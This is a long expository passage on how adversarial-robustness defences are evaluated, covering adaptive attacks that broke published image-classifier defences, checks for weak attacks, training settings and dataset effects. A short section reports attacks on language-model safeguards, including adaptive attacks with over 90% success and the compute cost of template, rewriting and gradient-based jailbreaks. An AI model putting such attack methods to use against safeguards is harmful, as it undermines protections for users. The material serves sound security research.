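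When researchers first evaluated these defences, they often assumed that a difficult attack wouldn't work. The paper on random resizing dismissed an attack over a larger set of random choices as "computationally impossible". The defence kept 32.8% accuracy in the paper's strongest test, but Athalye and colleagues reduced this to zero. The PixelDefend paper ruled out attacking the filter and the classifier together, because of vanishing gradients and the computation required. Athalye and colleagues attacked both and, like Uesato and colleagues, brought accuracy below 10%. A third defence, which randomly switches off neurons, was originally tested with a single gradient step.

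### Thirteen defences from 2020

Researchers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks. The share of papers that did so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They picked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and got past all of them. ("Nearly all" may be generous, since their own case notes describe three of the thirteen papers as having no explicit analysis of adaptive attacks.)

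They chose the defences to cover different ideas, so thirteen out of thirteen isn't an estimate of the failure rate among all defences. But they fixed the list before testing and reported every result. The table gives accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 for six of the defences.

| Defence | What the original test lacked | Reported | Retested |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | A black-box attack that queries the network itself | 50.0% | 0.16% |
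| Error-correcting codes | Numerically stable gradients | 57% | under 5% |
| Diverse ensemble | Enough iterations | 48% | 0% |
| Mixing the input with other images | Gradients averaged over the randomness | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Dropping and rebuilding pixels, with adversarial training | Gradients averaged over the randomness | 50% | 32% |
| Adversarially trained detectors | A loss that tracks the attacker's goal | 55% | 37% |

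Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the defences they examined. They found that papers commonly reused an "adaptive" attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without changing it to suit the new one, so the test was not really adaptive.

The detectors in the last row were the most carefully tested of the group, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected them to withstand attack. But the original attack used a flawed loss. The loss increased with the score of whichever wrong class was ahead, so the attack could increase it by raising every class's score equally, which leaves the classifier's answer unchanged. Even a perfect search could therefore have reached the highest possible loss without fooling the model. Checking for zero gradients or unfinished runs doesn't reveal this kind of error.

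Some defences kept some robustness when retested, but it often came from something other than the defence itself. The network behind the image-mixing defence scored 42.5% without any mixing, so the mixing had added about one point. Rebuilding pixels lowered robustness, since the same type of network scores over 40% with adversarial training alone. The likely reason is that adversarial training only works if the attack used in training finds real weaknesses, and a defence that hides its gradients hinders that attack as well as the tester's.

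### Checks that expose a weak attack

Carlini and colleagues collected checks that would have caught errors in real evaluations. One, which Pintor and colleagues later automated, is to raise the budget until the attack always succeeds. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a maximum-norm budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn any image solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy with ten classes. If accuracy stays higher, the attack is missing adversarial examples that exist. The paper on error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% at this budget. It cited the fall in accuracy as the budget grew as evidence against gradient masking, but it should have examined why accuracy stayed so far above 10%.

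Another check, which RobustBench also uses, is whether a black-box attack beats the white-box ones, a sign of misleading gradients. One of the 2018 defences, which encodes each pixel's brightness as a string of zeros and ones, had a reported accuracy of 80% against a white-box attack and 67% against a transfer attack. That gap already suggested misleading gradients, and Athalye and colleagues later reduced the accuracy to 30%. Carlini and colleagues advise comparing the attacks image by image, since an average can hide cases where only the black-box attack succeeds. The check is less useful for randomized defences, which also weaken most black-box attacks.

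A tester can check whether an attack stopped too soon by doubling the number of iterations and seeing if it succeeds more often. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget, white-box attacks generally converge within 100 to 1,000 iterations, while black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries. Convergence shows only that more iterations will not improve that particular attack. On the diverse ensemble, Tramèr and colleagues found that PGD stopped improving after 250 iterations, with accuracy at 10%. Repeating the attack and adding one of a different type brought accuracy to zero.

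Several cheaper checks catch the same kinds of error:

- An iterative attack should beat a single-step attack. If it doesn't, it is probably stuck.
- Random noise shouldn't find adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses. In the rounding example, more than a quarter of random changes within the budget would fool the classifier on the first point, where PGD reports no weakness.
- With the randomness of a defence frozen, the attack should succeed. If it still fails, randomness isn't what is stopping it.

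Carlini and colleagues call their list of checks "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defence could pass every check, and some of the strongest defences don't pass them all.

A more direct test is to plant a weakness and see whether the attack finds it. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) keep all of a network except its last layer. For each test image, they train a new last layer to separate slightly altered copies from copies altered as much as the budget allows. The most altered copies are adversarial examples by construction, so an attack that finds none is too weak to support any claim about the original network. They also run a random search of about the same length to check that the planted examples aren't too easy to find. The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed this test. Other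 researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and stronger attacks then broke the other two.

### Newer defences and language models

Tramèr and colleagues argued that no one can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own analysis. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested this by giving AI agents the papers and code of 51 real defences. The best agent broke 21% of them. Another agent broke 75% of 24 defences rewritten as teaching exercises, but only 13% of the real ones. These agents ran on models like Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now several generations old, so the figures are a poor guide to what agents can do today.

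Gradient masking is still a problem. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the literature, describes how filters built on diffusion models (a type of image generator) can give attackers incorrect gradients, and finds that no single procedure yet handles every form of masking. Some new defences mislead attackers on purpose. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes one that distorts the gradients attackers estimate from a model's output scores. The defence did better than two rivals against the more successful of two adaptive attacks, but these are only two of the many attacks someone might design. Adversarial training has lasted much better, though *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that it scales poorly to large models and lowers ordinary accuracy.

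The pattern has repeated with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences, most of which had first reported attack success rates near zero. Its adapted attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the 12.

### When a day of computing is worth having

Some defences make attacks require more computation without preventing them. Researchers disagree about whether such a defence has achieved anything if the best known attack on it takes a day on a rented graphics processor (GPU).

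Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence isn't more robust just because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. Carlini and colleagues add that few realistic attackers could run 100 iterations but not 1,000. Nasr and colleagues accept that security can depend on how much computation an attack needs, as it does in cryptography, but there the attacker would need more than any existing technology can supply. They don't think a defence meets that standard if an attack on it takes 24 hours on a cluster of GPUs.

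The best known attack gives only an upper bound on the effort needed to break a defence. For example, the inventors of random resizing thought one attack was impossible, but it turned out to be practical.

One reason to measure the effort an attack takes is that real attackers have limited resources. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compares a language model that complies with a harmful request at once with one that complies on the tenth attempt. With ten attempts allowed, both have a 100% attack success rate, although the second takes ten times the effort. The paper instead counts the arithmetic operations an attack uses, including those of any helper model and the judge, and plots the success rate against the average total.

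For a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, reaching 50% success took about 400 trillion operations with a gradient-based attack, 39 trillion when another language model rewrote the prompts, and 23 trillion with ready-made templates. The gradient attack needed 20 times as much computation as it did against the 0.5-billion-parameter version, while the templates needed less than three times as much. An attacker free to choose would use the templates, so the smaller increase is what matters. Even the gradient attacks took at most 10 GPU hours for 200 requests, or three minutes each.

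Cost and success rate combine into one figure. *TRACE* (2026) divides the average amount spent per target by the success rate:

$$\text{cost per success}=\frac{\text{average cost per target}}{\text{attack success rate}}$$

An attack that costs $1 per target and works 2% of the time costs $50 per success. Dividing this by the cost per success against the undefended model gives the factor by which the defence has raised the attacker's cost.

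Whether the higher price deters attackers depends on what a success is worth and whether they can reuse the work. If a GPU rents for $2 an hour, a day's search costs $48, which would deter someone who earns $5 per success and needs a new search each time. But if one search produces an input that works 10,000 times, each use costs less than half a cent. Attackers can also search on one model and use the result on another. When Ehghaghi and colleagues tried this, the attack succeeded on 15% of requests.

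In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let two early OpenAI reasoning models spend more computation before answering. Attack success fell towards zero on many tasks with unambiguous rules. It didn't for harmful requests where the rules left room for interpretation, because attackers found wordings that didn't clearly break the rules. The defender also has to spend the extra computation on every query, including honest ones, while the attacker spends computation only on attacks.

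A defence that forces an attacker to spend a day computing is useful against attackers who must repeat the search for each target and gain less than the computing costs. That doesn't justify calling the model robust, and the computing time needs checking again whenever someone finds a faster attack.

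## How training settings change a defence's measured strength

Even a well-designed attack can't identify what made a network robust. Researchers have to choose many settings to train a defended network, and these have nothing to do with their new idea. If they choose better settings than the people whose results they compare against, the settings may account for the whole improvement attributed to the defence.

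Several of these settings appear in the rule that updates the network's parameters θ during training. In its simplest form, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), one update is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\Big(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x_i',y_i)+\lambda\theta\Big)$$

The batch size $B$ is the number of images in each update. In adversarial training, each $x_i'$ is an image that the attack has altered. The learning rate η sets how far the parameters move, and the weight decay λ pulls them towards zero, which discourages the network from fitting the training images too closely.

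### Changing one setting at a time

*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) lists the settings used in 21 published versions of adversarial training for CIFAR-10. Batch sizes ranged from 32 to 256, and training lasted from 30 to 300 epochs (passes through the training data). The papers used three values of weight decay.

They then varied a baseline recipe one setting at a time, with the usual budget of 8/255. The baseline used SGD with momentum, a batch size of 128, a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005. The table gives some of the results for a small network (ResNet-18) and a larger one (WRN-34-10).

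| Network and change | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under 10-step PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, baseline | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| Larger, weight decay 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| Larger, batch size 512 | 86.29% | 50.17% | not given |
| Larger, batch size 512, learning rate 0.4 | 86.47% | 55.49% | not given |
| Small, baseline | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
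| Small, Adam instead of SGD | 83.20% | 48.87% | 44.04% |
| Small, training attack stopped early | 86.52% | 52.65% | 46.6% |

The lower weight decay reduced the larger network's accuracy under PGD by over 7 points, but its ordinary accuracy by only 0.2 points. Someone who chose the weight decay based on ordinary accuracy would have no reason to prefer either value. Networks with a low weight decay also start to overfit earlier in training, but this doesn't explain the whole gap. When Pang and colleagues cut the learning rate before overfitting began, the higher weight decay still gave better robustness.

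The points lost with larger batches were mostly due to leaving the learning rate unchanged. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so an epoch has about 391 updates with batches of 128 and only 98 with batches of 512. With the same learning rate and number of epochs, training with the larger batches therefore updates the parameters far fewer times. Multiplying the learning rate by four, to match the increase in batch size, recovered all but about one of the lost points.

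Adam, another popular update rule, adjusts the step separately for each parameter. It lowered the small network's accuracy under AutoAttack by 4.5 points. But Pang and colleagues report results for Adam at only one initial learning rate, 0.0001, so it might have done better with more tuning.

In the last row, the attack used for training stops early, so the network trains on milder adversarial examples. This raises ordinary accuracy by 4 points and lowers robustness by 1.9 points under AutoAttack. Under PGD the loss is less than 1 point, which makes the trade look good. On the larger network, one version of the method raised ordinary accuracy by 2.7 points and lowered robustness by 2.4 points under AutoAttack, but by only 0.2 under PGD. A team that tuned its defence against PGD alone would probably have adopted this version.

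Some settings matter less. Raising the learning rate or attack budget gradually at the start of training changed the small network's AutoAttack figure by at most 0.4 points. Pang and colleagues tested only CIFAR-10 and warn that their findings may not carry over to other datasets.

### Robust overfitting and the choice of checkpoint

The length of training has an even larger effect. In ordinary deep learning, people often train for as long as they can, because accuracy on new images tends to keep improving or at least not get worse. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found a different pattern in adversarial training, which they call robust overfitting. After a certain point, the network keeps getting better at resisting attacks on its training images but gets worse at resisting attacks on test images.

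In a repeat of the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy under PGD peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first cut in the learning rate at epoch 100, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it fell from a peak of 37.3% to 14.5% at a perturbation budget of 4/255. Accuracy also fell after its peak on two other datasets and under the Euclidean norm, though sometimes by only a point or two.

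Researchers save copies of the network during training, called checkpoints, and must choose which one to report. On CIFAR-10, the best and last checkpoints differ by 8 points. TRADES, a 2019 variant of adversarial training that penalizes the network for changing its answer when the image is altered, had a published accuracy of 56.6% under PGD. Its code stopped training one epoch after cutting the learning rate. When Rice and colleagues let it run to the end, accuracy fell to 49.4%. They also got 57.7% from the best checkpoint of plain adversarial training, using the same type of network and the same attack. They concluded that stopping early could match virtually all the recent gains from newer algorithms.

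Choosing the best checkpoint by its score on the test images is a form of cheating, since the test is then no longer independent. Rice and colleagues avoided this by holding back 1,000 training images and using those to choose the checkpoint. For a smaller network, the chosen checkpoint scored 53.1% on the test set, only 0.2 points below the checkpoint that did best on that set.

### When the baseline has a different recipe

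The comparison with TRADES had a hidden difference, though. Rice and colleagues trained their plain version with a weight decay of 0.0005, and TRADES used 0.0002. Pang and colleagues found that the two recipes, which also differ in how the attack starts and how some of the network's layers behave during it, can produce robust accuracies about 5 points apart. Most of this comes from the weight decay. They trained both methods with both values on the larger network and ran AutoAttack:

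| Method | Weight decay 0.0002 | Weight decay 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 48.72% | 52.19% |
| TRADES | 50.94% | 53.83% |

When both methods use the same weight decay, TRADES is ahead of plain training by 2.2 or 1.6 points, depending on the value. TRADES is behind by 1.3 points if it has the lower value and plain training the higher one, and ahead by 5.1 points if the values are swapped. So a setting that many readers would skip over can determine whether TRADES appears to help.

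The retuned TRADES also ranked first on the AutoAttack leaderboard among methods that used no extra training data. The four best earlier entries at the same budget were within one point of each other, so their order is weak evidence of which idea was best, unless their inventors happened to use equally good settings.

A more recent example involves weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the parameters during training and uses the averaged network at the end. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared 19 faster versions of adversarial training with the standard version, which trains against PGD. Standard training scored 44.33% under AutoAttack without weight averaging and 50.49% with it. Fifteen of the faster methods scored above 44.33%, one of them by 0.01 points, but none scored above 50.49%. The faster methods also used weight averaging, so the fair comparison is with the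 50.49% score.

### A setting that helps against one attacker and hurts against another

The best training settings also depend on the threat model. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, varied the learning rate of networks trained without adversarial examples. They tested the networks against two kinds of black-box attacker, both with a perturbation budget of 8/255. One used a transfer attack computed on ten networks of its own, and the other used Square Attack with 500 queries to the target per image.

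| Target | Learning rate | Ordinary accuracy | Under transfer attack | Under query attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One CIFAR-10 network | 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| One CIFAR-10 network | 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| Three CIFAR-10 networks, each trained on a third of the data | 0.001 | 83% | 66% | 32% |
| Three CIFAR-10 networks, each trained on a third of the data | 0.1 | 92% | 7% | 48% |
| One ImageNet network | 0.001 | 47% | 20% | 12% |
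| One ImageNet network | 0.1 | 69% | 11% | 34% |

A lower learning rate raised accuracy under the transfer attack and reduced it under the query attack. Zimmer and Karame report gains of up to 64% and 28%, which are percentage points, and both come from the group of three networks. The group's accuracy under transfer attack rose from 2% at a learning rate of 0.2 to 66% at 0.001, while its accuracy under query attack rose from 20% at 0.0001 to 48% at 0.1.

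They explain this by the smoothness of the network, meaning how gradually its loss changes as the input changes. A high learning rate tends to produce a smoother network. The attacker's own networks are usually smooth too, so their gradients partly align with the target's, and adversarial examples made on them transfer to the target. At a low learning rate, the target's gradients are nearly unrelated to those of the attacker's networks, but its loss curves more sharply. A smaller change to the input is then enough to fool the target, and an attacker who can query it finds such a change more easily.

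I would not read this as a recommendation to use a low learning rate, since the attacker's networks all had default settings.

An attacker who guessed that the target was trained with a low learning rate could train its own networks the same way, which might shrink the advantage. The low rate also reduced ordinary accuracy by 12 points on CIFAR-10 and 22 on ImageNet.

Zimmer and Karame searched 100 combinations of settings for a compromise. The best one for a single CIFAR-10 network gave 51% accuracy under transfer attack and 30% under query attack. Adversarial training gave 69% and 68%, with almost the same ordinary accuracy. Tuning these settings is therefore no replacement for adversarial training, although it takes much less computation.

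### Default settings that fail on new data

Training against PGD is slow because every update takes several attack steps. Faster methods use a single step, but they can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero within a few epochs. Meanwhile, accuracy under the single-step attack rises, sometimes above the accuracy on unaltered images. Robust overfitting is a different problem, which develops gradually and also affects training with PGD.

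*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) traces the collapse to the fixed step size. If the training attack always moves pixels by about 8/255, the network is corrected only at that distance. It can learn to give the right answer there and the wrong one closer to the original image. In one collapsed network, a single-step attack of size 2/255 did far more damage than one of size 6/255. PGD takes smaller steps, so it finds that weak region.

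SORA varies the step size. It compares the gradients before and after the attack step and shortens later steps if they differ, since that means the loss surface is curving. It also draws a random step size for each pixel value.

SORA was compared with rival defences on several datasets, using the settings that the rivals' inventors had recommended. On PathMNIST, a set of small images of bowel tissue, two rivals, N-FGSM and AAER, kept 1.90% and 1.89% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 35.54% for SORA. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, they kept 15.52% and 17.18%, compared with 18.56% for SORA. The recommended settings were therefore adequate on the ImageNet subset but failed almost completely on PathMNIST.

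The PathMNIST comparison favours SORA, because Teymourian and colleagues used PathMNIST to choose two of SORA's own settings. Raising one of them from 0.02 to 0.05 lowered SORA's accuracy under PGD on PathMNIST from 45.56% to 19.90%, and raised ordinary accuracy by almost 6 points. On CIFAR-10, the same change made a difference of 0.2 points, so nobody who tuned SORA on CIFAR-10 would have noticed how sensitive it is to this setting on PathMNIST.

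Teymourian and colleagues also searched for better settings for the rivals. They report that they either found none that worked well on PathMNIST, or found some that did much worse on other datasets such as CIFAR-10. This supports their claim that the rivals have no settings that work everywhere. But for a hospital that only needs to classify tissue images, results on CIFAR-10 don't matter, and the right comparison would be a rival tuned to PathMNIST.

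### What a fair comparison needs

The baseline needs the same training recipe and the same amount of tuning as the new defence. The recipe includes the type of network, the weight averaging and the rule for choosing a checkpoint. Suppose a new defence does nothing, and different settings give robust accuracies that follow a bell curve around 50%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If its developers report the best of 20 settings, they can expect about 53.7%, compared with 50% from a single run of the baseline. The useless defence appears to add 3.7 points, but the difference disappears on average if both methods get 20 tries.

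Training also depends on a random seed, which sets the network's initial parameters and the order of the images, so two runs with otherwise identical settings give different networks. For many methods, this changes measured robustness very little. Pang and colleagues trained their retuned TRADES with five seeds, and the standard deviation of accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.1 points at a budget of 8/255.

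Other methods are much less stable. Pan and Yao trained each method with three seeds on CIFAR-10, and the standard deviations ranged from 0.08 to 25.27 points. ELLE, a fast method that penalizes curvature in the loss, had the largest standard deviation and averaged 32.46%. Those two numbers would fit two runs near 47% and one near 3%, so a single run could have made ELLE look either competitive or ineffective.

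The spread for ELLE was only 3.46 points under 10-step PGD, so the weaker attack mostly failed to reveal the problem. Pan and Yao also used 10-step PGD to choose the checkpoints, which may be why they kept the bad network. Using a stronger attack only for the final evaluation doesn't help much, because the checkpoint has already been chosen with the weaker one.

Repeated runs also show which differences are too small to mean anything. In the same tests, a method called GradAlign averaged 47.99% and N-FGSM 47.77%, with standard deviations of 0.62 and 0.41. The standard error of the difference is

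$$\sqrt{\frac{0.62^2}{3}+\frac{0.41^2}{3}}\approx 0.43$$

The gap of 0.22 points is about half of that, so the two methods are effectively tied. But three runs are too few to rule out a rare collapse. If one training run in ten fails, three runs will all look normal 73% of the time.

### Is full retuning too expensive?

The usual objection to this much tuning is that it takes too much computing time. In Pan and Yao's tests, training one small network against PGD took almost two hours on CIFAR-10 and about eight hours on Tiny-ImageNet, which has larger images and more classes. Trying 100 combinations of settings for one method and one seed would therefore take about 8 days of GPU time on CIFAR-10 and 33 days on Tiny-ImageNet. Tuning can also cancel out the time that fast methods save. N-FGSM takes about 32 minutes on CIFAR-10, so trying four settings takes longer than one run of standard PGD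 training.

One response is for researchers to use the same training settings. Pang and colleagues recommend either tuning carefully on validation data or following a setup that others have tested for a long time. Pan and Yao followed such a setup, and training all 21 versions with three seeds on CIFAR-10 took about 52 GPU hours in total, which is well within reach of most research groups.

Using the same training settings for every defence can still understate the strength of a method that needs different ones. NuAT, another fast method, had the highest score of the fast methods on CIFAR-10 (50.10%) and the lowest on CIFAR-100 (14.41%). Teymourian and colleagues found that NuAT's usual penalty strength makes training collapse on datasets with many classes, so they lowered it from 4 to 1. Pan and Yao's low CIFAR-100 result may therefore be due more to a poor setting than to the method itself.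 *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had already concluded that no single group of settings works well for adversarial training in general. It proposes an automated search over the few settings that matter most, with a limit on the loss of ordinary accuracy.

Searching only a few settings costs much less. A team could try every combination of three weight decays and three learning rates, then train the best one three more times with new seeds. For standard training on CIFAR-10, those 12 runs would take about 23 hours and cost about $47 per method, at $2 an hour for a GPU. The objection is stronger for very large networks, where even one extra run may be unaffordable. Researchers can then at least report how many settings they tried for each method, and treat a lead of two or three points over an untuned baseline as no evidence that the defence works.

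## How the choice of test data changes the result

Some datasets give low robustness figures however well researchers tune the training. Without attacks, the best accuracies on MNIST (small grey-scale images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 differ by less than 3 points. With the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, an MNIST network kept 89.3% accuracy under attacks that could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 network kept only 45.8%, even though the attacks could change each pixel by only 8/255, about a tenth as much.

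Digits are simpler than photographs, which explains part of the gap in robust accuracy. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) found in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* that pixel values also matter. They nearly doubled robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by changing those values while keeping the objects recognizable.

### Why clean error and robust error behave differently

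Altering every image in a dataset with a reversible rule, such as inverting the colours, does not change the Bayes error, which is the lowest error any classifier can achieve when there is no attack. The best classifier for the original images does equally well on the altered ones if it first undoes the change. No classifier can do better on the altered images, because it could then also beat the best classifier on the original images, once they were altered the same way.

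The argument fails for robust error because the attacker changes the new images, and undoing the rule may turn a small change into a large one. Inverting colours doesn't affect robustness either, because it preserves distances, but most rules stretch some distances and shrink others.

Ding and colleagues illustrate this with artificial images of $d$ pixel values, each drawn uniformly and independently from 0 to 1. An image belongs to class 1 if its first value is above 1/2, and to class 0 otherwise. A classifier that checks this value makes no mistakes on unaltered images. An attacker who can change each value by up to ε can fool it only if the first value is within ε of 1/2, so the robust error is 2ε, or 6.3% when ε is 8/255.

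A reversible rule can rearrange these images so that the class depends on the sum of all the values, with class 1 for sums above $d/2$. The classifier that checks the sum still classifies every image correctly when there is no attack. But an attacker can shift every value by ε in the same direction, which moves the sum by $d\varepsilon$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so the attacker can move the sum by 96.

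The attack fails only on images whose sum $S$ is at least that far from the average, $d/2$. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often this can happen:

$$P\big(|S-d/2|\ge d\varepsilon\big)\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{Var}(S)}{(d\varepsilon)^2}\;\le\;\frac{d/4}{d^2\varepsilon^2}=\frac{1}{4d\varepsilon^2}$$

The $d/4$ is an upper bound on the sum of the variances of the $d$ values, since a number between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4. At 8/255 the right-hand side is 8.3%, so the robust error is at least 91.7%. The true figure is higher, because evenly spread values have a variance of only 1/12, which raises the bound to 97.2%. The standard deviation of the sum is then 16, so the attacker can move it by six standard deviations and succeed on practically every image.

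These robust errors are for classifiers that make no mistakes without an attack. If only robustness mattered in the second case, it would be better to always answer 1, which is right half the time whatever the attacker does.

When the budget changes along with the resolution, the two bounds move in opposite directions. ImageNet networks often use images of 224 × 224 pixels, and the usual budget is 4/255. At these settings, the robust error of the one-pixel classifier falls to 3.1%, while the bound for the sum rises to 99.3%. Real photographs aren't spread evenly over all possible pixel values, so this doesn't mean that higher resolution makes real classifiers less robust.

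### Digits with only two pixel values

Rounding every MNIST pixel to 0 or 1 barely changes how the digits look. Ding and colleagues used Wong and Kolter's certificate to train a network on the rounded digits and prove that its robust error was at most 3.00%. Its ordinary error was 2.35%. When they used the same method on the original digits, the bound was 37.70%.

Rounded digits are easy to defend at a budget of 0.3. The attacker can raise a 0 to at most 0.3 and lower a 1 to at least 0.7, so rounding the pixels again recovers the original image. A classifier that starts with this step is exactly as accurate under attack as without one. (The rounding filter in the earlier example gave only false robustness, because the attacker there could push values past the rounding threshold.)

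The difference between 3.00% and 37.70% probably exaggerates the effect of rounding, since certificates can be very loose. When Ding and colleagues used adversarial training and tested with PGD instead, robust accuracy was 98.1% on the rounded digits and 95.1% on the originals.

### Retraining on altered images

Ding and colleagues then made a series of gradual changes to both datasets and trained new networks on each version. They smoothed the digits, which adds grey edges to the strokes, and saturated the CIFAR-10 images, which pushes pixel values towards 0 or 1. Saturation at level $p$ replaces a pixel value $x$ with

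$$\hat{x}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{sign}(2x-1)\,|2x-1|^{2/p}$$

Level 2 leaves the image unchanged. At level 4, pixels of 0.4 and 0.6 become 0.28 and 0.72, so the difference between them more than doubles while the attacker's budget stays the same. Level 1 moves the original two pixels closer together, to 0.48 and 0.52.

| Training and test data | Ordinary training, no attack | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, under PGD |
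|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rounded | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, smoothing level 5 | 99.0% | 98.7% | 89.6% |
| MNIST, smoothing level 8 | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, saturation level 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, saturation level 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, saturation level 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
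| CIFAR-10, fully saturated | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

Saturating CIFAR-10 to level 16 lowered accuracy under ordinary training by 2 points but raised robust accuracy by 36 points. Full saturation destroyed useful information, since ordinary training then reached only 80.3% accuracy.

The CIFAR-10 attack was PGD with 10 steps, so the robust accuracies are probably somewhat too high. On the original data, the network classified 90.3% of the attacked training images correctly, compared with 43.2% of the attacked test images. This looks like the robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues described a year later, and using a better checkpoint might have narrowed the gap between the versions. But the trend also appeared in smaller networks that overfitted much less. Saturation to level 8 raised robust accuracy by 27, 29 and 35 points in three sizes of network.

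Saturating images before classifying them wouldn't protect a real system, because an attacker could alter the photograph first and saturation could then enlarge the alteration. For example, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 could change a pixel from 0.5 to at most 0.531. Saturation to level 4 would then turn 0.531 into 0.625, making the change four times as large.

Ordinary differences between cameras can also change the result. Gamma correction adjusts an image's brightness by raising each pixel value to a power γ. Ding and colleagues varied γ from 0.6 to 1.4 on CIFAR-10 and retrained each time. Models trained the standard way had almost the same accuracy at every γ, but the robust accuracy of adversarially trained models varied widely.

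For example, two dark pixels might have values of 0.05 and 0.10. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can make them identical, because changing both can close a gap of up to 0.063. Brightening the image with γ = 0.6 widens the gap to 0.085, which is too large for the attacker to close.

Changing a dataset can also make ordinary classification harder and robust classification easier. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothes, ordinary training reached 92.7% accuracy, and adversarial training reached 65.3% under attack. When Ding and colleagues reduced the images to outlines, the figures were 88.3% and 86.6%. A developer who tested a defence only on the outlines would think it much stronger than one who tested it on the original images.

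### Explanations that didn't work

Ding and colleagues could not fully explain these effects. One possible explanation was that saturated images leave the attacker less room, since a pixel at 0 can't get darker and a pixel at 1 can't get brighter. On fully saturated images, this limit cuts the volume of permitted changes by a factor of almost $2^{3000}$. But when they let the attack go outside the range from 0 to 1, robust accuracy fell only from 79.7% to 79.4% on fully saturated images and from 43.2% to 43.0% on the originals.

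Another possible explanation was that saturation moves images of different classes further apart. The distance between classes tended to rise with robust accuracy. To test whether this distance was the cause, Ding and colleagues reduced the contrast of the rounded digits until their classes were as close together as those of the digits at smoothing level 3. Robust accuracy was still 98.6% on the rounded digits, compared with 91.3% on the smoothed ones.

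The rounding argument explains that result. Reducing the contrast changes the pixel values to about 0.09 and 0.91, and a change of 0.3 still can't push either past 0.5. Average distance doesn't capture this. But the argument doesn't extend to images with many intermediate values, and it doesn't predict how much a given amount of smoothing or saturation will lower or raise robustness.

### The amount of training data

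On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose with more training data and was still rising when Ding and colleagues had used the whole training set. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) argue that the amount of data is the main factor in robust performance. They trained networks with built-in certificates on parts of CIFAR-10, keeping the total computation constant. Each doubling of the data raised certified accuracy at a Euclidean budget of 36/255 by about 5 points.

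They use an artificial problem to explain why robust learning can need more data. Each input has many large coordinates, equal to +1 or −1, and a single tiny one. The sign of the tiny coordinate always gives the right class, so ordinary learning is easy. An attacker can set that coordinate to zero, so a robust classifier has to use the large ones. These also determine the class, but through an arbitrary table with a separate entry for each combination, which takes more data to learn.

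With 50,000 training examples, the construction uses 22 large coordinates, which have about 4.2 million possible combinations. The training data cover at most 1.2% of these, and the learner can only guess on the rest. Its robust accuracy therefore averages at most 50.6%, although a perfectly robust classifier exists.

CIFAR-10 is similar in some ways. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which its images vary most, leaving only about 2% of the variation. An ordinary network still reached about 85% accuracy on what was left. These faint patterns help with ordinary classification, but an attacker can easily overwrite them.

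Developers now often generate extra training images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 500 million images, most of them synthetic, and got 73.71% under AutoAttack. That is about 20 points more than Pang and colleagues' retuned TRADES achieved with the 50,000 original images and a smaller network. The dataset was 10,000 times as large, so the gain averaged only about 1.5 points per doubling. The gain is still large enough to hide the effect of most new defences, so a fair comparison needs both defences to use the same extra data.

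### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted formulas to their training runs to predict what larger networks and datasets could achieve. The formulas predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. They suspected that the test itself was the cause, because an attack within the permitted limits can sometimes change what an image shows, so that its original label no longer fits.

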